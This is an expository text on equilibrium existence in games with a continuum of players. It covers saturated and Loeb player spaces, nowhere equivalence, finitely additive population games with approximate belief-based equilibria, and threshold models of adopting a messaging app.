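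Pure equilibria can come arbitrarily close to the uniform distribution. Suppose we cut the population into 100 equal intervals, and players choose i in one interval, −i in the next, and so on. Then the share of players choosing from any interval of actions is within one percentage point of its share under the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution itself is not an equilibrium state, so the set of equilibrium states is not closed.

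Using the unit interval as the set of players rules out a state in this game. In the game with the bar, it restricted only which players stayed at home, and the even split was always possible.

### Relabelled players and finite versions

We now relabel the players as in the game with the bar. If i is below 1/2, player i gets the payoff function that player 2i had before, and otherwise the one that player 2i − 1 had. Again μ stays the same, but each payoff function now belongs to two players. For example, players 0.2 and 0.7 both want 0.4 or −0.4. If every player below 1/2 takes the positive number and every other player takes the negative one, the state is exactly uniform. He and colleagues point out that this state requires the two players in almost every pair to choose differently.

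So two games with the same payoff distribution can have different sets of equilibrium states. Gérard Debreu had noticed a similar difficulty in markets, and Yakar Kannai published an example in 1970. In it, each trader has two best bundles of goods at the equilibrium prices, and whether a particular distribution of goods can arise depends on how many traders share each endowment. Aumann conjectured that the difference would disappear if distributions that can be approximated arbitrarily closely were also counted, and Hart, Hildenbrand and Kohlberg proved this in 1974.

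Versions of the game with finitely many players do not have this difficulty. Suppose there are 2k players, and player j is content with j/(2k) or −j/(2k). If even-numbered players take the positive number and odd-numbered players the negative one, everyone plays a best action. With four players, the actions are −1/4, 1/2, −3/4 and 1. As k grows, the payoff distributions converge to μ and the equilibrium states converge to the uniform distribution, which is therefore a limit of equilibrium states but not an equilibrium state of the limiting game on the unit interval.

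### A game with no pure equilibrium

In *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in games with a continuum*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1997) gave examples that settled questions left open since Schmeidler's 1973 paper. One of their games, with actions between −1 and 1, has no pure equilibrium. Its players again have two best actions, but only at the uniform state. At any other state, a small extra payoff breaks the tie and pushes the population towards the uniform state.

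A variant from He and colleagues makes this easy to follow. Each player chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and a side, left or right. In the uniform state, half the population is on each side, with its numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let d be the distance between the actual state and the uniform one. (They use the Prohorov distance, which is small if we can turn one state into the other by moving nearly everyone's action only slightly.) Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width d/2, and label them left, right, left, right and so on. If s(a) is the distance from a to the nearest edge of its stripe, player i's payoff is

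- ½s(a) − |a − i| if the player's side matches the label of the stripe,
- −½s(a) − |a − i| if it doesn't.

If d is zero, there are no stripes and the payoff is simply −|a − i|.

Suppose d is 0.2, so the stripes are 0.1 wide. Player 0.13 is in the second stripe, which has the label "right", and is 0.03 from its edge. Choosing 0.13 and the right side yields 0.015, while choosing 0.13 and the left side yields −0.015. Moving to the middle of the stripe, at 0.15, would raise the first term by 0.01 but incur a penalty of 0.02. In general, the penalty for changing the number is at least twice any gain, so all players choose their own number and the side on the label.

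If d is positive, almost everyone therefore has a single best action, and the best side alternates from stripe to stripe. He and colleagues prove that the resulting state is at most one stripe's width, d/2, from the uniform one. In equilibrium the resulting state is the actual state, which is at distance d from the uniform one, so d would be at most d/2. This is impossible for positive d, so d is zero and the state is uniform. Everyone is then indifferent between the two sides, and half the players in every interval must choose each side. No measurable profile on the unit interval can do this, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

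The game does have approximate pure-strategy equilibria. If successive intervals of players, each of length 0.01, alternate between left and right, the state is at most 0.01 from uniform, and nobody can gain more than 0.0025 by switching.

If we relabel the players so that each payoff function belongs to two of them, the game has an exact pure equilibrium, because one player in each pair can go left and the other right. According to He and colleagues, Khan and Sun had already published two games in 1999 that have the same payoff distribution, but only one of them has a pure equilibrium. Aumann's conjecture about markets therefore has no counterpart for these games, because an empty set of equilibria cannot approximate a nonempty one.

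### Why the action set must be uncountable

In these examples, a player can be identified from their action. If every player chooses their own number, the state determines the share of players in each interval who went left. The payoffs depend only on the state, so the game is anonymous, but they can depend on the behaviour of infinitely many groups at once. Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t| has no pure equilibrium for the same reason, although its payoffs depend directly on the players' names.

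Suppose instead that players can choose only the numbers 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995, each paired with left or right, and that d measures the distance from the state in which all 200 actions have equal shares. The players between 0.13 and 0.14 all prefer the number 0.135. If the lower half of this group chooses left and the upper half right, and every other group does the same, the state is uniform and nobody can gain by switching. We can now infer only a player's group from their action, and because the population is atomless, we can divide each group in any proportion.

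A game with any atomless player space has a pure equilibrium if its action set is compact and either finite or countably infinite, such as {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}. Mas-Colell's theorem gives an equilibrium state x. The marriage lemma, applied to players instead of payoff functions, then shows that the population can be divided into groups, one of size x_a for each action a, so that a is a best action at x for every member of its group.

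With uncountably many actions, x_a can be zero for every a, as it is at the uniform state. Each group must then have size zero, so the lemma no longer gives a way to divide the population.

Even with a continuum of actions, Carmona's result guarantees a pure equilibrium when there are only countably many payoff functions, so a game with no pure equilibrium needs uncountably many payoff functions as well.

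### Loeb spaces and saturated spaces

In the finite versions, even-numbered players take the positive number and odd-numbered players the negative one. The points of the unit interval are neither even nor odd, but the players in a hyperfinite Loeb space can be. Peter Loeb introduced these spaces in 1975 using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers. The players are numbered from 1 to N, where N is an infinitely large whole number that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. The size of a group is the number of its members divided by N, rounded to the nearest real number. A single player has size 1/N, which rounds to zero, and Loeb showed how to extend these sizes to an ordinary atomless measure.

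If player j's best actions are j/N and -j/N, again rounded to real numbers, the even-numbered players can take the positive action and the odd-numbered players the negative one. The even-numbered players make up half of every stretch of the population, so the state is uniform.

Khan and Sun (1996), in *Non-Atomic Games on Loeb Spaces*, announced that pure equilibria exist in games with a continuum of actions if the players form a Loeb space. Loeb spaces are also homogeneous, which means that if two assignments of payoff functions to players have the same distribution, relabelling the players turns one into the other, except on a group of size zero, while preserving the size of every group. Games with the same μ then have the same equilibrium states, so the difference between the original and the relabelled game disappears.

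Keisler and Sun (2009), in *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, identified the property that makes Loeb spaces work and showed that it doesn't depend on nonstandard analysis. A player space is saturated if it is atomless and meets the following condition. For every joint distribution τ of payoff functions and actions, and every assignment G of payoff functions to players whose distribution is the marginal of τ, there is a profile f with

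λ∘(G, f)⁻¹ = τ.

In other words, however we assign the payoff functions, some profile produces τ. (The full definition covers joint distributions on any two complete separable metric spaces, not only those of payoff functions and actions.)

Equivalently, a space is saturated if, for every group of positive size, no countable collection of groups can approximate all its subgroups as closely as we like. The unit interval is not saturated, because the finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints form a countable collection that approximates every measurable group this closely. One saturated space is the one in which each player is a list of uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently. Any assignment of payoff functions depends on only countably many entries of the lists, so some other entry is unrelated to payoffs. In the game with two best actions, each player can choose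 the positive best action if this entry is below 1/2 and the negative one otherwise.

Keisler and Sun prove that, for any uncountable compact set of actions, an atomless player space is saturated if and only if every game on it has a pure equilibrium. Saturation is sufficient because Mas-Colell's theorem gives an equilibrium distribution τ, and saturation gives a profile that produces τ.

For the other direction, Keisler and Sun use the 1997 game without a pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium distribution, the players with each payoff function divide evenly between their two best actions. If a space is not saturated, it contains a group of positive size that has, in effect, no more subgroups than an interval has. We can assign payoff functions to this group that distinguish all its subgroups. The members' actions are then a function of their payoff functions, which makes an even division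 impossible. Keisler and Sun conclude that a space that improves on the unit interval in almost any respect is already saturated.

Saturation also solves the problem with limits. If the joint distributions produced by equilibria of a game on a saturated space converge, some equilibrium produces the limit. *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria in nonatomic games with infinite-dimensional action spaces* shows that saturation also works when actions, such as consumption plans over time, are points of an infinite-dimensional space. For every infinite-dimensional action space, some game on the unit interval has no pure equilibrium, but every game on a saturated player space has one.

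### Nowhere equivalence

Saturation is a strong requirement because it has to guarantee an equilibrium for every assignment of payoff functions. For a particular assignment, an ordinary player space may be enough. Suppose that players are the points of the unit interval, but only the odd-numbered decimal digits of a player's name affect the payoff. Player 0.3719 then has two best actions, 0.31 and −0.31. Since the second digit doesn't affect payoffs, players can take the positive action if it is below 5 and the negative action otherwise. The state is then uniform, so the unit interval is enough for this assignment.

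He and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition, which they call nowhere equivalence. Let 𝒯 be the collection of all measurable groups of players, and let ℱ be the collection of groups that we can describe in terms of payoff functions alone, such as "everyone who wants a number between 0.3 and 0.4 or its negative". The condition is that, within any group of positive size, some subgroups cannot be described in terms of payoff functions, even approximately up to a group of size zero. In symbols, 𝒯 is nowhere equivalent to ℱ if for every D in 𝒯 with λ(D) > 0 there is a subgroup D₀ of D in 𝒯 such that

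λ(D₀ △ (D ∩ E)) > 0 for every E in ℱ,

where △ denotes the players who belong to exactly one of the two groups.

In the original game with two best actions, each player has a different payoff function, so ℱ contains every measurable group and the condition fails. The condition also fails in the relabelled game, because the players below 1/2 all have different payoff functions. That game can produce the uniform state, but not a state in which one third of the players with each payoff function take the positive number. The condition holds in the example with decimal digits, and whenever there are only countably many payoff functions.

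The condition also holds if we replace each player i with a continuum of players (i, t), where t runs from 0 to 1, who all have i's payoff function. The player space is then a square instead of an interval. Hart, Hildenbrand and Kohlberg had used this construction for markets. Wei He and colleagues caution that it may not be appropriate if the payoff functions are meant to represent what is peculiar to each individual.

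**Why the condition is sufficient.** If ℱ is generated by countably many groups, as it always is in games without traits, nowhere equivalence holds exactly when we can give each player a number U(i) between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with payoffs. The numbers must be spread evenly within every group in ℱ, so

λ(E ∩ {U < t}) = t · λ(E) for every E in ℱ and every t between 0 and 1.

We can use such numbers to construct a pure profile from any equilibrium distribution τ. Suppose that, under τ, half the players with a given payoff function take action a, 30 percent take b and 20 percent take c. Among these players, we assign a to those with U below 0.5, b to those with U from 0.5 to 0.8, and c to the rest. Doing this for every payoff function gives a profile that produces τ. The construction is similar with a continuum of actions. U serves the purpose of a random draw, but it is a fixed attribute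 of each player, so nobody randomises.

To show that the condition is necessary, He and colleagues construct, for every whole number n ≥ 2, a game like the one with left and right but with n sides. In any pure equilibrium of this game, exactly 1/n of the players in every group in ℱ must choose each side. So if all games with these payoff groups have pure equilibria, the population can be split in this way for every n.

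Now suppose that nowhere equivalence fails. Then there is a group D of positive size in which every subgroup can be described in terms of payoff functions, so members of D with the same payoff function must all choose the same side. If n is large enough, a positive share of the population have payoff functions for which more than 1/n of the players with that function belong to D. For each such function, the members of D who have it cannot all choose the same side, because only 1/n of all players with that function choose each side. This contradiction shows that nowhere equivalence must hold.

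This proof uses a different action set for each n. *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* (He and Sun, 2013) shows that the condition is necessary even with a single action set, which can be any uncountable compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. An atomless player space is saturated exactly when 𝒯 is nowhere equivalent to every collection ℱ generated by countably many groups.

The condition also has practical uses. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's 2011 model of coerced labour has a continuum of employers who differ in productivity and choose how much to produce and how much to spend on guns. They prove that an equilibrium distribution exists, but elsewhere they use pure strategies of individual employers, which that proof does not provide. Wei He and colleagues fill this gap by adding groups of employers that cannot be defined by productivity.

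### Arbitrary traits and payoffs that depend on who does what

The theorem of He and colleagues also covers games with traits, provided the traits form a complete separable metric space, as ages or vehicle weights do. *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (Otsuka, 2025) removes this restriction. The family ℱ now contains the groups we can describe by payoff functions and traits. If 𝒯 is nowhere equivalent to ℱ, there is a pure equilibrium for any measurable space of traits. No distance between traits is needed, and ℱ need not be generated by a countable list of groups.

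Otsuka first uses a fixed-point theorem to find an equilibrium distribution of traits, payoff functions and actions, as Mas-Colell did for payoff functions and actions. With arbitrary traits, the space of these distributions may have no metric, so the proof cannot rely on sequences. Otsuka then shows that the numbers U(i) still exist when ℱ is not countably generated, and uses them to turn the distribution into a pure profile.

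A trait can even be the player's own name, in which case payoffs may depend on the joint distribution of players and actions, as in Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t|. That game has no pure equilibrium on the unit interval, but suppose we replace each player t with a continuum of players (t, s), and let S_t be the lead of +1 over −1 among all players whose first coordinate is below t. If everyone with s below 1/2 chooses +1 and everyone else chooses −1, S_t is zero for every t, and nobody can gain by switching. Otsuka's result guarantees a pure equilibrium for all continuous payoffs of this kind. These payoffs distinguish players only by groups in ℱ, here those defined by t, so players with the same t can still be split between actions according to s.

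Without countable generation, nowhere equivalence is sufficient but no longer necessary in games without traits. On a saturated player space, every such game has a pure equilibrium even when ℱ is all of 𝒯, although 𝒯 is never nowhere equivalent to itself. Otsuka leaves open whether nowhere equivalence is necessary when payoffs may depend on the joint distribution of players and actions.

### Large societies or the unit interval

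The finite versions suggest that the missing equilibria are an artefact of the way we model large societies rather than a feature of the societies themselves. Every finite version of the game with two best actions has exact pure equilibria, and their states converge to the state that the unit interval excludes. In 2014, Lei Qiao and Haomiao Yu constructed another sequence of finite games that have exact pure equilibria but converge to a game with none. In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, Khan and colleagues found the same in a game with two actions and a continuum of traits.

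Stronger evidence comes from keeping the unit interval and changing only which groups have a size. In 1944, Shizuo Kakutani extended length to many more subsets of the interval, and the resulting player space is saturated. M. Ali Khan and Yongchao Zhang showed in 2012 that a much smaller extension, generated by countably many groups, is enough to give the 1997 game a pure equilibrium. The players and their payoff functions stay the same, and each payoff function still belongs to a single player. But the extension gives a size to a group that contains exactly half of every interval, so its members can take the positive number and everyone else the negative one. Because changing the measure alone restores the equilibrium, the failure cannot be due to the number of players or their payoff functions.

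The unit interval adds a restriction on behaviour. If every player has a different payoff function and these vary continuously along the interval, then in a measurable profile most players act much like others with nearly the same payoff function, though nothing in the description of the game requires this. Khan and Sun (1997), in *On Loeb measures spaces and their significance for non-cooperative game theory*, argue that Lebesgue measurability goes against the noncooperative element of the situation and is partly responsible for the failure. Players who choose separately have no reason to ensure that the set of players choosing each action is measurable.

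A description of what people want may not determine what they do, because an equilibrium can require people with the same or nearly the same payoff function to behave differently. A richer player space adds other differences between these people, but no reason for them to act on those differences. A player who is indifferent between left and right has no incentive to choose the side that keeps the population evenly divided. Saturated spaces have many more measurable groups than the unit interval, but some groups may still have no defined size. Shapley's objection to measurability therefore remains unless we give every group a size, which means weakening the rule for adding sizes.

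## A population in which every group can be measured

Shapley raised his objection with Schmeidler in a conversation in the early 1970s. In one mathematical sense, the unit interval has more subsets without a length than with one. If the drivers who choose road A form a subset without a length, road A's share of the traffic is undefined, and so are the travel times and payoffs.

Pradeep Dubey and Shapley raised a related problem in a 1994 paper on markets. By Lusin's theorem, every measurable profile becomes continuous if we leave out a suitable group of players, which can be as small as we like. With only two roads, continuity means that each remaining driver takes the same road as all remaining drivers close enough to them on the interval. People who decide independently have no reason to match their neighbours.

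Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond to both problems by giving every subset of players a size, under a weaker rule for adding sizes. Any assignment of actions to players is then a valid profile with a well-defined state.

### Finitely additive sizes

An ordinary measure is countably additive, which means that if we divide a group into a finite or infinite sequence of pieces, the sizes of the pieces add up to the size of the group. A finitely additive measure has to satisfy this rule only for finitely many pieces. Suppose the players are the natural numbers and each has size zero. A countably additive measure would then give the whole population size zero, so only a measure that is finitely but not countably additive can make every player negligible and still give the population a positive size.

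One such measure starts from natural density. We calculate what share of the first k players belongs to a group, and let k grow. The even numbers have density 1/2, the multiples of ten 1/10, and the square numbers zero, since only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares. For some groups the share does not converge. Players whose numbers begin with 1 make up 11 of the first 99 players but 111 of the first 199, and their share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9.

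Natural density can be extended to all groups in many ways, and depending on the extension, the numbers beginning with 1 can have any size from 1/9 to 5/9. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) traces this lack of uniqueness to objects that provably exist in standard set theory, although nobody can give an explicit example of one.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow any set of players and any finitely additive measure on all its subsets, provided that for every ε > 0 we can divide the population into finitely many groups, each smaller than ε. With natural density, sorting the players by the last three digits of their numbers gives 1,000 groups of size 0.001. Under this condition we can still split any group in any proportion, so indifferent drivers can divide between two roads as they do in Schmeidler's model.

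### A game without any equilibrium

Suppose players 1, 2, 3, … choose between a narrow shortcut and a main road, and an extension of natural density measures the size of groups. If a share x of the players uses the shortcut, player t receives 1/t − x there and x − 1/t on the main road. Player t therefore prefers the shortcut when x is below 1/t. For player 2 this means less than half of the players, and for player 100 less than 1 percent.

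If x is positive, only players with numbers up to 1/x are willing to use the shortcut. There are finitely many of them, so their size is zero, which contradicts x being positive. If x is zero, everyone prefers the shortcut, so x must be 1, which is also a contradiction. Randomising does not help, because at most one player is indifferent at any x. This game therefore has no equilibrium, even a mixed one, whereas Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t| has a mixed equilibrium.

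Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues adapted the example from *Modeling large societies* (Khan, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) and believe the original was the first well-behaved nonatomic game known to have neither a pure nor a mixed equilibrium.

With finitely many drivers, the game does have an equilibrium. If there are 10,000 drivers, the first 100 take the shortcut, or 1 percent of the traffic. If there are a million, the first 1,000 take it, or 0.1 percent. The shortcut's share approaches zero as the population grows, but an empty shortcut is not an equilibrium of the infinite game.

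Stinchcombe (2018), in *Mislaid Pieces in Finitely Additive Population Games*, attributes the failure to missing players. As t grows, the payoff functions approach that of a driver who tolerates no traffic on the shortcut. The set of players whose payoff functions lie within any given positive distance of this limit has size 1, but no player has the limit function itself. If every player had it, all drivers could take the main road in equilibrium.

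Countable additivity prevents this. The players who tolerate a share of 1/10 on the shortcut are among those who tolerate 1/100, who are among those who tolerate 1/1,000, and so on. Together these growing groups include every player, so under a countably additive measure their sizes would have to approach 1, but here they are all zero.

According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' summary, Khan, Qiao and colleagues show that every game on a given player space has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the measure is countably additive. Schmeidler's theorem establishes that countable additivity is sufficient, and a variant of the shortcut game is enough to show that it is necessary. If a measure is not countably additive, there is a shrinking sequence of groups E₁, E₂, E₃, … that starts with the whole population, has no player common to all its groups, and never falls below some positive size δ.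 In the variant, the players who belong to Eₙ but not to Eₙ₊₁ tolerate a share of up to 1 − δ + 1/n on the shortcut.

- If the shortcut's share is at most 1 − δ, everyone wants to use it, so its share would have to be 1.
- If its share is above 1 − δ, everyone willing to use it lies outside one of the groups Eₙ. These players make up at most 1 − δ of the population, which is too few.

Stinchcombe also works through a second game from the same research, which does not even have an approximate equilibrium. The main road always gives a payoff of 0. The shortcut gives 1 if at most half the drivers use it. As the share using it rises above half, driver t's payoff there falls at rate t until it reaches −1, at a share of 1/2 + 2/t. If at most half the drivers are on the shortcut, everyone on the main road could gain 1 by switching. If more than half are on the shortcut, all but finitely many of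 them get −1 and could gain 1 by switching. So in every state, at least half the population could gain 1.

Each player's payoff in this game is continuous, but there is no common limit on how steeply payoffs fall. The population as a whole behaves like the drivers in the earlier example, where the police close a road once half the traffic uses it. With a countably additive measure, some limit on the steepness would hold for all but an arbitrarily small part of the population.

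### Beliefs that are almost right

Since exact equilibria may not exist, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use an approximate concept, the ε-estimated equilibrium. Each player t has a belief β_t about the shares choosing each action. A function f_t(a, β_t, x) measures how badly this belief fits what the player observes after taking action a when the true shares are x. A profile σ is an ε-estimated equilibrium if there are beliefs such that, for almost every player t,

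- u_t(σ(t), β_t) ≥ u_t(a, β_t) for every action a,
- f_t(σ(t), β_t, x) ≤ ε.

Here x may be the state of the whole population or of a part that the player observes. Players choose optimally given their beliefs, but those beliefs may be slightly wrong, as they might be after many days of learning from traffic.

In the first shortcut game, suppose everyone believes that 1 percent of drivers use the shortcut. Only the first 100 players are then willing to use it. Together they have size zero, so the true share is zero and everyone's belief is wrong by one percentage point. In the second game, suppose the odd-numbered players believe that 49 percent use the shortcut and the even-numbered players believe that 51 percent do. The odd-numbered players take the shortcut, and all but the first few even-numbered players take the main road. The true share is 50 percent, so everyone's belief is again wrong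 by one percentage point.

The second case also shows a weakness of the concept. When the share is exactly 50 percent, the shortcut gives a payoff of 1, so half the population gives up a large gain because of a tiny error.

An ε-estimated equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, even if payoffs are discontinuous, provided two conditions hold. First, for any true shares, each player must have some belief that fits perfectly. Second, the functions f_t must be equicontinuous in the true shares, meaning that a small change in the shares changes the fit only slightly, with the same bound for all players.

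The proof again looks for a fixed point, but it can't rely on best responses having a closed graph. In the first shortcut game, almost everyone's best response to any positive share on the shortcut is to avoid it, but everyone's best response to a share of zero is to use it. So for each state x, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider all states that can arise when players respond to beliefs that fit x to within ε, with some margin to spare. These states form a nonempty convex set. If a state can arise from x, it can also arise from every state close enough to x, because the same beliefs still fit well enough. Felix Browder's 1968 fixed-point theorem uses this property in place of a closed graph.

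If the payoffs are equicontinuous too, small errors in beliefs reduce a player's payoff only slightly, and there is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which almost nobody can gain more than ε by switching. In the first shortcut game with ε = 0.01, players below 200 can take the shortcut and all others the main road. Equicontinuity does not require similar tastes. For example, it holds whenever each player's payoff is the average result of meeting a random member of the population and all results lie between 0 and 1.

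Al-Najjar's (2008) *Large games and the law of large numbers* presented an earlier finitely additive model, which placed countably many players on a dense grid and also allowed any assignment of actions to players. Tolvanen and Soultanis (2012), in a correction of the same title, found an error in the proof of one of his theorems and proved two slightly weaker versions. Al-Najjar's equilibrium is a single profile that works for every ε. In the first shortcut game, everyone taking the main road is such an equilibrium, because player t could gain 2/t by switching, and so for any ε only finitely many players could gain more than ε.

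Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that such a profile may not exist. Suppose we change the payoffs only when the shortcut is empty, to 1 for the shortcut and 1/t for the main road. If the shortcut is left empty, almost everyone now loses nearly 1. If a positive share x uses it, almost all of these drivers lose about 2x. We can make this loss as small as we like by reducing x, but no single profile makes it smaller than every ε.

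### What commuters can observe

The function f_t can represent different kinds of information, and three existing equilibrium concepts are special cases.

In a **self-confirming equilibrium**, players receive a message that depends on their own action and the state, and their beliefs must fit this message. Suppose commuters can drive, which takes 20 + 30x minutes if a share x drives, or take a train, which always takes 35 minutes. In the Nash equilibrium, half of them drive. Now suppose each commuter learns only how long their own trip took and expects all the others to drive, which would make driving take 50 minutes. They all take the train, arrive after 35 minutes as expected, and never find out that the road is empty and driving would take 20 minutes. If they could see the traffic, their beliefs would have to be correct, and this could not be an equilibrium.

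Elliot Lipnowski and Evan Sadler introduced **peer-confirming equilibrium** for games with finitely many players, who know how their peers behave but may be wrong about everyone else. In the version for large populations, each player responds to a belief close to the true share of their peers choosing each action. Suppose the earlier roads, with travel times of 20 + 20x_A and 10 + 40x_B minutes, serve a city where half the drivers live in the north and half in the south. Northerners dislike the tunnel on road B as much as 15 extra minutes of driving, and southerners don't mind it. If drivers assume that the whole city behaves like their own neighbourhood, three quarters of the northerners and half of the southerners take A. Road A then takes 32.5 minutes and B takes 25, so southerners on A could save 7.5 minutes by switching. In the Nash equilibrium, all northerners take A, all southerners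 take B, and both roads take 30 minutes. The example works only if drivers observe their neighbours' choices but not their own travel times, since southerners on A expect a trip of 30 minutes and would notice that it takes 32.5.

**Berk–Nash equilibrium.** Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's concept covers players who consider only certain shares possible and believe whichever of these best fits the truth. On the same two roads, suppose nobody minds the tunnel, but 60 percent of drivers are convinced that A always carries between 60 and 80 percent of the traffic. These drivers all take B, and the rest, who have no such preconception, all take A. The true share on A is therefore 40 percent, but the drivers on B believe it is 60 percent, the closest value they consider possible. They expect B to take 26 minutes and A 32, but B takes 34 and A 28. More information about traffic would not change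 their minds, because they rule out the true share.

The existence theorem gives approximate versions of all three. The peer-confirming version needs no continuity assumption beyond those in the model. For self-confirming equilibria, the messages must be equicontinuous in the state. For Berk–Nash equilibria, exactly one belief must always fit best, and players must not consider shares arbitrarily close to zero.

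All three concepts still tie beliefs to something true about the population. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026, *All Games Have Equilibria*) think it is far too limiting today to assume that people see the world correctly. They have begun to study populations in which social media companies' software selects what each person sees.

### Countable additivity or free choice

*Modeling large societies* argues for keeping countable additivity because equilibria then exist and the infinite model behaves like an idealised limit of large finite ones. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prefer to keep all profiles and accept approximate equilibria.

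Shapley's objection matters less for equilibrium than for the description of the game. To check whether a measurable profile is an equilibrium, we only need to know what happens when one player deviates. The profile remains measurable after the deviation, so the comparison never involves undefined payoffs. But those payoffs do matter if we want to describe how people who choose freely arrive at an equilibrium, or what happens when many of them deviate at once.

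Finite additivity also does not determine what the undefined payoffs should be. If the drivers on road A are those whose numbers begin with 1, the road's share of the traffic can be 20 percent under one extension of natural density and 50 percent under another. The payoffs are defined, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of measure that nobody can write down explicitly.

Stinchcombe proposes restoring the missing players with nonstandard analysis. In one version of the second shortcut game, the added players have infinitely large numbers, and the share on the shortcut exceeds one half by an infinitely small amount. Half the drivers on the shortcut receive 1, and the payoffs of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No profile of the original game gives this result, and spreading the added players differently can give a different result. The measure on the enlarged population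 is countably additive again, as on the Loeb spaces of the previous section, so we recover the equilibrium only by giving up the ability to measure every group.

Khan and colleagues make a broader case for finite additivity in *All Games Have Equilibria*, where they prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies, whatever the sets of players and actions. This does not contradict the shortcut games, because the joint distribution of everyone's choices may itself be only finitely additive, and then the players' individual probabilities no longer determine the expected share on the shortcut.

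The relation between these equilibria and those of Schmeidler's model is not yet fully known. Khan and colleagues report that Mas-Colell's version has an exact equilibrium distribution if, for every ε > 0, all but ε of the population have payoff functions arbitrarily close to some compact set. The first shortcut game meets this condition, because almost all its players have payoff functions arbitrarily close to that of the driver who tolerates no traffic. The second doesn't, because its payoff functions become steeper without limit.

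## Adopting a technology when tastes differ

Pure equilibria went missing on the unit interval when many players were indifferent and had to divide in exactly the right way. In most applied models almost nobody is indifferent, because each player's payoff contains a personal part that varies smoothly across the population. If F⁰_a(x) is the payoff that everyone gets from action a at state x, and θ_a is a player's own taste for that action, then

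u(a, x) = F⁰_a(x) + θ_a.

The taste stays the same whatever the others do, like the commuters' dislike of the tunnel. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2019) notes that this form is common in models of choice between a few options, such as competing products.

A game of this kind is a Mas-Colell game. Each list of tastes θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n) gives one payoff function, so the distribution of tastes in the population determines the payoff distribution μ. If F⁰ is continuous, the game has an equilibrium distribution by Mas-Colell's theorem.

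Suppose that the tastes also have a density, as heights or incomes do in most models. A player is indifferent between actions a and b at state x only if θ_b − θ_a is exactly F⁰_a(x) − F⁰_b(x). That is a single number, and the group of players with exactly that difference has size zero. So at every state almost everyone has one best action, and every equilibrium is pure. The equilibrium condition becomes an equation in x alone:

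x_a = the share of players for whom a is the best action at x.

Ely and Sandholm (2004) prove in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I* that each solution of this equation belongs to exactly one equilibrium, ignoring groups of size zero. In the lunch example, by contrast, several equilibrium distributions had the same state. Here the state determines who does what, so players with the same tastes take the same action and the equilibrium distribution is symmetric. By weak equivalence, every assignment of these tastes to named players has a pure equilibrium that produces this distribution, even on the unit interval.

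Ties also disappear in some games where people differ in how they react to others. Ely and Sandholm show this for randomly matched players who each have their own payoff matrix, if the distribution of matrices has a bounded density and the matrices lie within a bounded range.

### Two messaging apps

Suppose everyone uses either a new messaging app or an old one. An app is more useful when more people have it, so each app gives its users a payoff of J times its share of the population. Each person also has an attachment t to the old app, which is negative for those who like the new one better. If a share x of the population uses the new app, the new app gives a payoff of Jx and the old one gives J(1 − x) + t. A person therefore prefers the new app if t is less than J(2x − 1).

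Let t have a logistic distribution with scale s, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero. The share of people with an attachment below z is 1/(1 + exp(−z/s)), and half the population lies between −1.1s and 1.1s. The equilibrium equation is then

x = 1/(1 + exp(−J(2x − 1)/s)).

An even split always solves the equation, because both sides then equal 1/2. To see whether there are other solutions, we can compare the slopes of the two sides. The left-hand side has slope 1, and the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve with slope (2J/s)·p(1 − p), where p is its height. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the curve's slope is at most J/(2s), which it reaches at x = 1/2.

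If J is at most 2s, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, so the even split is the only equilibrium. If J is greater than 2s, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at 1/2, so it lies above the diagonal just to the right. At x = 1 it lies below the diagonal, because some people prefer the old app even when nobody else uses it. The curve must therefore cross the diagonal a second time between 1/2 and 1, and by symmetry it crosses a third time below 1/2.

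With s = 1 and J = 1, the only equilibrium is 0.50. With J = 3, the equilibria are about 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. At 0.93, everyone with an attachment below 2.58 uses the new app, including many who would rather have the old one. At 0.07, only people who prefer the new app by more than 2.58 use it. In both of these equilibria, the 86 percent of people with attachments between −2.58 and 2.58 use whichever app most others use.

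Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, analyse logistic models of this kind, in which people want to conform but choose separately. They also find several equilibria when social interactions are stronger than a threshold. In the app game that threshold is 2s, so conformity has to be strong relative to the spread of tastes.

When there are several equilibria, a small improvement can have a large effect. Suppose J is 3, s is 1 and 7 percent of people use the new app. Its developers add features worth b to everyone. As b rises from zero to 0.41, the lowest equilibrium rises gradually to about 20 percent. At b ≈ 0.415 it merges with the middle equilibrium at 21 percent. For larger b, both disappear and the only remaining equilibrium is near 96 percent. If the developers then removed the features, 93 percent would still be an equilibrium, so adoption need not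 fall back to 7 percent.

### Thresholds

We can also describe each person by the share of users at which they would switch. With attachment t, someone prefers the new app once x exceeds

1/2 + t/(2J).

A person with a value below zero adopts even if nobody else does, and a person with a value above one never adopts. An equilibrium is a solution of x = G(x), where G(x) is the share of people whose value is below x.

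Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) starts from such thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person gains on balance from acting. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling analysed a similar model at about the same time, with a smooth distribution of preferences, and also found that it could have several equilibria. His applications included attendance at seminars, pick-up volleyball and jaywalking.

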